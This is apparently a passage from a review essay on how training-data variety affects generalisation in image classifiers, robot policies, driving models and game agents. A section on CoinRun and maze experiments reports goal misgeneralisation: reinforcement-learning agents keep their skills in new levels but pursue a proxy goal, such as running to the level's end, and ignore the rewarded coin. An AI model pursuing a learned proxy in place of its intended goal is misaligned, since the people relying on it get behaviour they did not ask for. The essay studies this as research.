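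To judge such a claim, we need to separate robustness from general skill, because a better classifier tends to do better everywhere. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2020, in a study of natural shifts, meaning shifts that arise in the world and not from software that blurs or distorts an image. They found that models lose some accuracy when they move from one image dataset to another, that better models also do better on the new one, and that robustness to artificial distortions need not carry over to natural shifts. Their measure, effective robustness, is the accuracy that a model $f$ achieves in the new environment beyond what its accuracy in the known one would predict:

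$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{known}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the trend among ordinary models. Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy on familiar images get 60% on new ones, and those with 90% get 72%. A model that scores 80% on familiar images and 70% on new ones then has an effective robustness of 10 points. A model that scores 90% and 72% has none, even though it scores higher on the new images.

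CLIP had a great deal of effective robustness by this measure, and in 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues found that the distribution of its training data was responsible. The number of images, the use of captions instead of category labels, and the training objective contributed little. Models trained on the same data had similar effective robustness even when their architectures and training objectives differed.

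That finding seemed to support training on varied data, but it had two possible explanations. CLIP might have learned something general about objects from the wide range of web images, or it might simply have trained on plenty of drawings.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by removing drawings from the training data. They started from a web collection of about 200 million captioned images, labelled a sample by hand, and trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. They made the classifier strict enough that about 98% of the images it accepted as photographs were photographs. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of equal size but different composition,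 and cleaned the test sets in the same way.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP without drawings, its accuracy on drawings fell by more than half, while its accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The drop was about the same at every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs didn't make up for the missing drawings. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still generalised well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 11 million renditions had remained in that training set, so the model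 had still seen millions of other sketches.

This is the coverage effect from the previous section, measured on real images. A wide training set made an unfamiliar kind of image familiar. This helps anyone who needs a model to recognise sketches, and the reason hardly matters to them. But the score on sketches doesn't show how well the model will do on kinds of images that the web doesn't supply.

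For example, *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) compared handwritten-digit classifiers trained from scratch with small classifiers built on CLIP's features. Both were equally good on clean digits. When the researchers added random noise to every pixel, the CLIP classifiers did worse, with a gap of more than 40 percentage points for one type of network. The researchers suspect that this is because such noise is very rare in CLIP's training data. Rotation is much more common in that data, and the CLIP classifiers were only slightly worse under small and moderate rotations and much better under large ones.

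The models did learn something about drawings from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues gradually added drawings to training sets of different sizes, and the models that started with more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy. Broad training may therefore reduce the number of examples needed to adapt a model to a new kind of image, even if some are still needed.

### Quantity or diversity?

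The web is both large and varied, so the success of web-scale training doesn't show which property matters. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) changed one property while holding the other fixed. They pretrained networks on different sets of images, trained each network further on the wildlife photographs from WILDS, and measured its effective robustness on photographs from new cameras.

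Robustness depended mainly on the number of pretraining images. Pretraining on 5,000 images was about as good as no pretraining, while 25,000 gave a clear improvement, even though the wildlife set has about 130,000. Diversity had little effect once the total was fixed. With either 60,000 or 300,000 images in total, using four times as many categories, with a quarter as many images in each, made no difference. Drawing each broad category from twelve narrower ones instead of four made no difference either. Networks pretrained only on inanimate objects became just as robust at recognising animals as networks pretrained only on animals.

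Some changes to the training data did affect robustness. Computer-generated fractal patterns helped much less than the same number of natural images, and coarser labels reduced robustness somewhat. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that diversity stops mattering above a certain level, and they note that a dataset made by repeating one image would obviously fail.

The experiment doesn't show that a developer should collect more data and ignore variety. The researchers varied the kinds of object in the pretraining images, not the environments in which the same animals were photographed, and they then trained every network on photographs from the same set of cameras. The study therefore leaves open whether 200 cameras would beat 20 with the same total number of photographs, which is the comparison a wildlife project would care about. Ramanujan and colleagues also note that pretraining gives no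 such boost on the satellite images in WILDS, so its benefit depends on the task.

Benjamin Cohen-Wang, Joshua Vendrow and Aleksander Madry offered an explanation for such differences in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You* (2024). They found that pretraining can help when a model extrapolates poorly, but not when the problem is a bias in the task dataset. For example, if a classifier has only trained on cows in daylight, pretraining on a broad collection may give it features that still work at dusk. But if all the cows in the task dataset stand on grass and all the camels on sand, pretraining also gives the classifier better features for recognising grass, and training on the task still rewards using them. To remove that bias, the developer has to change the cow and camel pictures.

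Wiles and colleagues had found that pretraining didn't always help on the wildlife photographs. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ramanujan and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Wiles and colleagues compared accuracy under shifts they had constructed from the data, while Ramanujan and colleagues compared effective robustness, using a score that gives rare species as much weight as common ones. A claim that pretraining makes wildlife classifiers more robust therefore needs to specify both the shift and the measure.

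Training on varied examples of the misleading features themselves may work better, but it can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) took two models that answer questions about images, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and trained them further on a mixture of ordinary images and images in which a familiar association misleads. It raised the share of misleading images in steps from zero to 100% while keeping the total number of images fixed. As the models met more types of misleading association, they got better at handling types they had never seen but worse on ordinary images, perhaps because some of their accuracy there had come from shortcuts. The number of types rose together with the share of misleading images, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from the larger share of misleading images.

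### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy in known environments often predicts its accuracy in new ones. They evaluated hundreds of models under many natural shifts and plotted each model's accuracy in new conditions against its accuracy in known ones. After a rescaling that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line on many datasets. For the wildlife photographs, they trained models on 129,809 images from 243 cameras and tested them on 42,791 images from 48 other cameras. Models pretrained on ImageNet fell along one line, and models without that pretraining fell along a lower one.

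The pattern means that a model that performs better in known environments will probably perform better in new ones too. The drop in accuracy may still be large, and every model on the line may be too inaccurate to use.

Some researchers also took the line as evidence that spurious correlations are rare in practice. If models often gained accuracy by relying on misleading features, the models most accurate on familiar data should do worst on new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, dispute this inference, arguing that a test dataset can expose reliance on a misleading feature only if that reliance causes errors in the dataset. They derived conditions under which a shift reveals such reliance, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they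 audited still showed the line, which suggests to them that these datasets don't test whether models rely on misleading features.

In the coloured digits example, the colour rule beats the shape rule in training but does far worse in the test environment, where colour is usually wrong. If colour were right 85% of the time there too, the colour rule would win in both environments, and the results would show accuracy on the line. The colour rule would be just as fragile, but the test would not reveal it.

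How much this criticism matters depends on what a benchmark is for. If real shifts seldom reverse a misleading correlation, then a dataset with accuracy on the line may represent deployment fairly well, and pooled training may be good enough for most purposes. A developer who needs assurance about rare and serious failures needs a harder test. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen and his co-author Sanmi Koyejo emphasize such uses, and cite a model that detected collapsed lungs from the tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. They suggest looking for datasets in which an event such as a pandemic has broken the usual associations.

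A second study suggests that the standard datasets already contain these failures, but averaging hides them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They searched the test images for subsets where models with higher accuracy in known environments tended to have lower accuracy in new ones. In one dataset of wildlife photographs, the training images came from three camera locations and the test images from a fourth. The correlation between accuracy at the training locations and accuracy at the new one was 0.89 across all the test images, but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 (16%). Images in this subset tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras. The other test images, such as a daylight shot with a bobcat in the centre, resembled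 the training data.

A search over thousands of images might turn up a subset with almost any property, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and tested them on others. They also checked that the subsets weren't just difficult images, and found only a weak correlation in the images that models most often got wrong. The subsets made up about 6% of the test images in a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, 40% of the tumour slides from one hospital and about three quarters of a set of chest X-rays. The preprint calls the positive correlation "often" an artefact of averaging, while the published abstract says only that it "can be" one. The more cautious wording better fits this variation in subset size.

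Good performance in one new environment also doesn't reliably predict good performance in another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tracked language models' scores on several shifted test sets during training and removed the part of those scores that general improvement could explain. After this adjustment, doing better than expected on one test set sometimes went with doing better on another and sometimes with doing worse, depending on the model and the pair of test sets.

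### Mild and strong shifts

A model that is robust to a mild shift can lose that robustness when the same kind of shift gets slightly stronger. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* made ten increasingly noisy versions of the handwritten digits and trained networks on clean and slightly noisy ones, using pooled training and more than 20 special methods. The networks that did best at mild noise levels were often much worse than others at stronger ones. In one case, the best networks lost more than 10% of their accuracy when the noise increased by one level. Using larger networks or adding more training environments narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

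The researchers traced the failures to the features the networks used. Networks trained on pooled data relied on small local details, which identify a clean digit very well but disappear under heavy noise. Networks trained with a method that held up better under strong noise relied on quite different patterns and were equally accurate on clean digits. Tests on clean or slightly noisy digits therefore did not reveal the difference between them.

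Training a classifier on the most extreme conditions available doesn't always prepare it for milder ones. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits handled the noise levels in between, but networks trained on upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse at slight rotations than networks trained only on upright ones. In tests with photographs edited to simulate poor light, adding very dark images to the training set even reduced accuracy on normal ones. For shifts like rotation and lighting, a developer who wants a model to work across a range of conditions may need training data from the middle of the range as well as the ends.

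## Do robots and driving models trained in more places work better in new ones?

The wildlife studies did not settle whether training on photographs from 200 cameras works better than training on the same number from 20. Robotics researchers have made this kind of comparison directly by spreading a fixed amount of data over more or fewer rooms and homes. Robots trained on data from more places generally did better in new ones, which is the strongest direct evidence for the claim. The evidence from driving is more limited, partly because a standard test mostly uses places the models have already trained on.

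Most of the robots in these studies learn by imitation. A person demonstrates a task many times, and a neural network learns to predict the next movements from the camera images. Roboticists call the resulting network a policy.

### The value of another room

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which people can carry into ordinary rooms without bringing a robot. They focused on two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its mat. For each task, they recorded demonstrations in 32 environments, trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of those environments, and tested every policy in eight new ones. Testers scored each step, and the policies ran in random order to reduce the effect of the testers' expectations.

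Policies trained in more environments scored higher in new ones, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Lin and colleagues then varied the object too, so that each environment had its own bottle or mouse. The shortfall from a perfect score of 1 roughly followed a power law,

$$1 - \text{score} \approx \beta X^{-a},$$

where $X$ is the number of environment-object pairs and $\beta$ and $a$ are positive constants fitted to the data. Under a power law, every doubling of $X$ removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. The mouse policy scored about 0.93 with 32 pairs, and Lin and colleagues predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191. A power law through those two points has $a \approx 0.53$, so each doubling removes about 30% of the shortfall. Going from 32 pairs to 64 would add about 0.020 to the score, and going from 64 to 128 would add about 0.014. The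 second step takes twice as many new rooms, so each of them is worth only about a third as much as a room in the first step.

Nobody has tested that prediction, and each curve is fitted to only six data points. If some failures come from a slipping gripper rather than an unfamiliar room, the curve will level off before it reaches 0.99. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) compared 76 policies trained with different numbers of objects and also found diminishing gains, but exponential and saturating curves fitted them best. It is therefore safer to conclude that the first few additions help most than to predict how well a policy trained in a thousand rooms would work.

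Extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Extra objects in the same environment also stopped helping once there were enough environments. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) gives the pouring scores, which rose from 0.14 with one environment to 0.74 with sixteen when each environment had one object. Using four objects in each of the sixteen gave 0.73. Lin and colleagues recommended recording in as many environments as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each.

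They tried this method on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new environments with new objects. Success rates varied widely between environments. The pouring policy averaged an 85% success rate, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the eight test environments.

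The method also depended on pretraining. The policy scored 0.90 on pouring when its vision network had first trained on a large general collection of images, but 0.03 when the same network started from scratch with the same demonstrations. Data from 32 rooms could adapt a network's general visual skills to one task, but wasn't enough to teach it those skills.

### A hundred homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested longer household jobs. The model, built at the company Physical Intelligence, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a wheeled, two-armed robot. The researchers trained versions of it on recordings of this type of robot from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Because the datasets differed in size, they set the length of training so that every version saw the same number of unique samples.

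Black and colleagues tested each version in mock homes that were not in its training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed, and its score was roughly the share of steps it completed. Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. For comparison, they trained another model on data from the test homes, and the 104-location model did about as well, so being in an unfamiliar home hardly lowered its score. It could still fail to finish a task, since a robot can also drop dishes in a kitchen it has trained in.

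This result also depended on other training data. In the first stage of training the full model, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing housework. These included recordings of fixed robot arms in many homes and of various robots in laboratories, as well as images and text from the web. When Black and colleagues left out these sources and trained only on data from the 104 locations, performance was much worse. It was much worse even when they trained only on data from the test homes themselves.

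In further tests, removing the data from either the fixed arms in homes or the laboratory robots clearly reduced performance. Removing the web data made no clear difference to the four household jobs, but it made the robot worse at following instructions to pick up kinds of object that were missing from its robot data.

Even the version trained on 3 locations had already learned from other robots in many homes, so the experiment measures how much additional locations help a robot after broad training. Each new home also supplied new household objects, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of new rooms. As the number of locations grew, the robot got better at picking up both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object, but it improved faster on the familiar kinds.

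### Which kinds of variety help?

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied separately several kinds of variety that usually occur together. They drew three samples, each containing 10% of a collection of more than a million recordings, all from one type of robot. They pretrained a model on each sample, trained all the models further on the same examples of four tasks (wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich), and tested them on a real robot.

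| Pretraining sample, all the same size | Average score |
|---|---|
| All recordings from a random 10% of scenes | 0.33 |
| All recordings of the 10% of tasks most relevant to the tests | 0.36 |
| A random 10% of the recordings of every task | 0.46 |

The second sample should have had an advantage, because Shi and colleagues chose its tasks for their relevance. About 71% of its recordings contained the skills needed in the tests, compared with 59% in the third sample, but the second sample still did worse. Limiting the scenes also lowered performance more in unfamiliar conditions. With new objects and surroundings, the fully varied sample beat the one with few scenes by 0.13 and the one with few tasks by 0.08. In familiar conditions, the two margins were similar.

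Variety of robot bodies was not essential. Shi and colleagues compared a model pretrained on data from a single type of robot with one pretrained on a public collection covering 22 types, including the arm used in one of the simulated tests. With 125 training examples per task for that arm, the model pretrained on many robots did slightly better. The two were equal at 250 examples, and the single-robot model did better with more than that. On a different real robot, the single-robot model averaged 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the other. The two collections also differ in quality and consistency, so the comparison doesn't show that variety of robots is useless.

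The π0.5 results may still be consistent with this. Removing data from other robots hurt performance, but those robots had also worked in other homes and on other tasks, so removing their data removed several kinds of variety at once.

Differences between human demonstrators can make a robot's policy worse. Suppose two people move a bottle along the same path, one twice as fast as the other, and the policy has to predict the next second of movement from the current image. The bottle moves 10 cm in that second in one demonstration and 20 cm in the other. Nothing in the image shows who is demonstrating, so a policy that minimises its squared error will predict 15 cm, which matches neither person. More flexible policies can represent both movements, but they have to use data to learn a difference that is irrelevant to the task.

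Shi and colleagues trained a second network to predict the usual speed in each situation and rescaled the demonstrations to match it. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data would have. They kept the differences in path because a robot may need different strategies, such as approaching an object from the left or from the right.

The result is evidence against inconsistent speed, but they didn't compare many demonstrators with few, so it isn't evidence against using more people. *EgoVerse* (2026) found that a model trained on more demonstrators generalised better to new people. However, it measured this on recorded data instead of in robot trials, and the benefit of extra demonstrators shrank as the number of scenes grew.

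The variety in training also has to match the change the robot will face. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) trained an existing robot policy further by trial and error on different numbers of objects. After training on one or four objects, the policy did worse than the original on new objects, but after training on eight it did better. So a little variety may be worse than no extra training if the policy becomes specialised in the few examples it was trained on.

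Training a robot in more rooms doesn't necessarily give it the variety it most needs. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that general-purpose policies are usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting and background. A company could record training data in a thousand kitchens with the camera mounted in the same spot on every robot, and the policy might still fail when someone moves the camera.

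### New roads

Tests of driving models are often a weaker measure of performance in new places than they appear. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark built from recorded drives in four cities, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a second version that divides the same recordings by area, trained models on each version, and compared the models on 7,941 scenes that neither version had used in training.

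The three models that used cameras or laser sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, on a scale of 100, when their training data came from other areas. A model without sensors, which can't recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. For the model with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points at spots that a training drive in the standard version had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. Some models trained on the standard version predicted the layout of roads that no camera could see, so they had evidently memorised the places.

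Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from the standard training data. Two of the models then lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. An earlier study had removed Pittsburgh and found no drop, but it tested a different model on partly computer-generated scenes. Adding a city to the training data can therefore improve driving in that city without improving it much elsewhere.

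*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) has the same problem. It trained a model to predict how road users move, and found that combining two driving datasets reduced prediction error by 16.5% compared with using the same amount of data from one. But the test drives came from the added dataset, so the result shows the benefit of covering the test region. It doesn't show whether the model would also do better in a third region.

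Mallak and Maalouf (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*. They used a simulator based on real recordings and described each environment by five factors: rural or urban, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained a model on rural summer days, then added rural summer nights, and then urban summer days. The table shows how often the model completed a drive under some of the test conditions.

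| Test condition | Rural day only | With rural night | With rural night and urban day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural summer day, dry (in all training sets) | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Urban summer day, dry | 60.6% | 70.1% | not tested as a new condition |
| Urban summer day, rain | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Rural spring day, dry, with animals | 99.3% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Rural winter day, snow | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

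Adding rural nights raised success on dry urban days by almost ten points, although neither training environment was urban. This is some evidence that the model generalised beyond the conditions it was trained in. But success on rainy urban days fell slightly, and it rose well above its starting level only after the researchers added urban driving. They ran about 100 test drives per condition, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. They also don't make clear whether they kept the total amount of training data the same.

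The choice of conditions sometimes mattered as much as the amount of data. In a simpler model, going from 5 to 14 recorded summer drives raised average success in unfamiliar conditions from 52.4% to 57.2%. Training on a single autumn drive gave 51.5%, while training on five spring drives gave 45.4%. A model trained on five snowy winter drives succeeded about 98% of the time when one factor changed, compared with 65% for the model trained on five summer drives. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that exposure to hard conditions can partly replace scale. However, the comparison somewhat overstates the winter model's advantage, because each model was tested on changes from its own training condition, so the tests were different.

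Pretraining made a larger difference than any of these changes. When Mallak and Maalouf gave the driving model visual features from networks pretrained on large general image collections, average success in unfamiliar conditions rose from 57.2% to between 84.0% and 88.5%. Their experiments were all in simulation. On real roads, companies often still expand city by city and collect new human driving data in each one, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

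### Randomised simulators

A simulator can produce variety much more cheaply than a car or a team of people with grippers. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings at random during training. Josh Tobin and colleagues used it in 2017 to transfer neural networks from simulation to the real world. The simulator doesn't have to match reality exactly, because if a policy has worked with many combinations of lighting, colour and friction, the real world may be close enough to one of them. In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, widening the range of random settings as the hand improved.

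*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a recent version. Its simulator uses more than 200,000 indoor scenes and randomises the lighting, surface materials, friction, weight distribution and camera positions. It also adds noise to the demonstrated movements, so that the policy learns from situations where something has gone slightly wrong. The researchers generated 1.7 million demonstrations this way and trained a policy called MolmoBot on them, without any recordings from a real robot.

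In four real settings, MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of trials at picking up objects and placing them as instructed. A version of π0.5 trained on real recordings from the same type of arm succeeded in 39.2%. Some of MolmoBot's advantage came from its network design, because a policy with the design of π0.5's predecessor succeeded in only 46.5% of trials when trained on the simulated data. In the harder task of pulling open real doors, the robot grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, although hardware faults also interfered.

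It isn't clear how much the number of simulated places contributed. When the MolmoBot researchers increased it while keeping the amount of data fixed, the effect was small. But *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) spread 1,000 demonstrations of a cup-stacking task over between 10 and 1,000 simulated worlds, and success in 100 unseen scenes rose steadily with the number of worlds. Perhaps adding a scene helps less in MolmoBot's simulator because the lighting, materials and cameras already vary so much within each scene.

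Domain randomisation can only vary what the simulator represents. If the simulator treats every object as rigid, varying friction won't prepare a robot for a wet towel. Wider ranges can also make a policy perform worse, because a robot that can't detect how slippery a cup is has to grip every cup in a way that works for the slipperiest. Running many simulations at once doesn't necessarily add much variety either. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance and movement controller trained in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments and transferred directly to the company's humanoid robots. Those environments could be copies of a few situations with different random settings, which would be much less varied than 200,000 homes.

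### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure published a test of a newer model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of trials in which they had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. A model without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. A partly made bed counted as a failure, as did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety.

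The homes and objects were new to the robots, but both models had trained on the same examples of the three tasks, recorded elsewhere, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report. The models differed only in their pretraining, so the test shows that pretraining on a large amount of human data helped in unfamiliar homes. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variety of places in that data and how much from its quantity.

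Robots do much worse on a wider range of household jobs. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, examined the two best entries in a 2025 competition for household robots in simulated homes. Both build on π0.5. On 20 moderately difficult tasks, such as preparing a lunch box or clearing a desk, they met an average of 26% and 19% of each task's goals. In recordings of the winning model, the robot sometimes mixed up its tasks and put a shoe in the fridge.

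When Rasouli and colleagues reran the published winning model on the competition's tasks, its scores on some of them differed from the official ones by more than 27%. They suspect that slight differences in how the simulator drew light and shadow changed what the robot did. The competition also based its scores only on where the objects ended up, so damage along the way didn't count. When Rasouli and colleagues removed credit for objects that the robot had dropped or left tipped over, the winner's score for rearranging a kitchen fell from 0.275 to 0.175.

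## Do agents trained on varied games, tasks and partners cope better with new ones?

A program can generate new computer game levels almost instantly, so researchers can vary an agent's training as much as they like. Game agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a reward when they achieve something the designer wants, and adjust their behaviour to collect more. Training on many generated levels helps agents handle new levels of the same game. But they may pursue the wrong goal in those new levels, and their skills carry over much less to a different game or task.

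### Ten thousand levels

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games in which a generator determines each level's layout and artwork, and where and when objects appear. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on the full range of levels the game can generate.

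With small training sets, agents did much better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so the improvement came from the number of levels, not from extra practice. Past a certain point, larger training sets even raised scores on the training levels in many games, although agents had less practice on each level. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide range of levels acts as a natural curriculum.

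They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, with any failure ending the run. The agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Putting the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

In all these tests, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. This is close to the situation Dwork and colleagues' guarantee covers, where old and new environments are random draws from one source. The tests don't show what happens when there is a change in something the generator had always kept fixed.

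### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for getting past obstacles to a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game with the coin always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

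Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what earned it rewards in training. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

Counting the coins an agent collects can hide the problem, because an agent running right will pick up some by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a repeat of the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That was only 3.63 percentage points above the baseline, and the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

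Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels (2,000 in a set of 100,000). Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. The other 98% of levels varied in many ways, and the agent learned from them how to get through unfamiliar levels. But in every one of them, reaching the coin meant reaching the right-hand end, so the agent could not have learned from any number of them which of the two mattered.

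The difference in reward was small. By a rough calculation, an agent that runs right and gets 59% of randomly placed coins misses about 820 of the 2,000, or 0.8% of all the training levels. This was apparently enough for agents to learn to go for the coin, probably because doing so loses no reward in the other levels. In the coloured digits example, colour had to become much less reliable before ignoring it improved accuracy, because shape was wrong a quarter of the time. In CoinRun the coin always brings the reward, so even a few levels with the coin in an unusual place favour going for it.

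The exceptions don't have to cover every possible coin position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then handled coins anywhere in a level.

But a little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner in the test too, wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Perhaps heading for the corner kept working well as long as it brought the agent close to the cheese.

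Designers also have to think of the right variation. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had established whether the goal was defined by colour or shape, and a designer who hadn't considered the question would have had no reason to add red lines.

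Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent can only misgeneralise its goal if its training was varied enough to give it robust skills. If the CoinRun agent had trained on only a handful of levels, it would probably have memorised a series of moves and got stuck in any new level. Because it trained on many varied levels, it was better at getting through new ones, but it went to the wrong place.

### Calm training for noisy games

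Training under test conditions isn't always best either. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) compare this to tennis, where practising indoors may be better preparation for a windy match because the player can learn the basics undisturbed. They built simple versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout and worked out each game's transition function, which gives the probability that a move in one position leads to each possible next position. They then added random noise to these probabilities, redrawn before each game, so that the game occasionally jumped to a position it could not normally reach.

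One agent trained in the noisy game and another in the version without noise, and both were tested in the noisy game. The agent trained without noise scored higher in several of the 60 variants of the three games. The same happened with some changes that a player would recognise. In PacMan, for example, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ones.

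To find out why, Bono and colleagues compared which moves each agent had tried in which positions. The two agents had mostly explored the same combinations where the calm-trained agent won, and their exploration overlapped less where it lost. An agent that has never been in a certain corner of the maze won't have learned what to do when noise puts it there. The association was modest, with rank correlations of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. Overlap in exploration also explains why calm training does no harm better than it explains why calm training helps. Calm training presumably helps because noise makes it harder to tell a good move from a lucky one.

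Most of these agents stored a separate value for each move in each position, and trained for 1,000 games. Unlike an agent with a neural network, an agent with such a table can't apply what it learned in one position to a similar one, so it misses much of the benefit that variety might bring. Bono and colleagues also ran some tests with a neural network, but they list deep reinforcement learning and real-world environments as open questions. They suggest that robots might learn essential skills in simplified settings first. That seems reasonable, but the result is weak evidence against training robots in many homes.

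### New partners

When an agent works with others, they are part of its environment. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without practising together first. Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, often prepares it badly for this. The copies settle on a convention, such as always passing each other on the left, and the agent then can't cope with a partner who passes on the right. Population-based training is meant to fix this by creating many partners with different habits, then training the agent to work with all of them.

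Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer games that DeepMind released in 2021, tests how agents perform with players they did not train with. Agents first learn a game among themselves, and researchers then place them in the same game with these new players. Some games reward cooperation, while others put the players' interests in conflict. A good score shows that an agent can handle unfamiliar players in a game it already knows.

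Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested whether training in varied environments could make up for a lack of varied partners. Their first test was a simple game in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and must reach different green squares. Players trained by self-play may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, which fails with a partner who learned the reverse. Players trained with a population of partners can learn to take whichever square their partner leaves, but they fail when the squares move. Jha and colleagues trained a third type of agent by self-play, randomizing the squares and starting positions. They kept the original arrangement out of its training, and the agent scored 0.931 there with new partners, close to an ideal player's 0.955.

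They then moved to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver food in a cramped kitchen. Their generator can produce more than $10^{17}$ kitchens, while earlier studies had used at most five. They trained every method for 3 billion steps and tested the agents with partners from separate training runs.

In the five standard kitchens, the agent trained across many kitchens cooperated better with new partners than agents trained in the test kitchen itself, including the population-trained ones. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the population-trained agents and those trained with E3T, the leading method for single kitchens, all scored zero. Jha and colleagues think that agents trained in one kitchen learn sequences of moves, such as going to the third cell from the left, while agents trained in varied kitchens have to learn what the task requires. Habits specific to one layout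 are of little use in another, as are habits that depend on a partner sharing them when the new partner doesn't.

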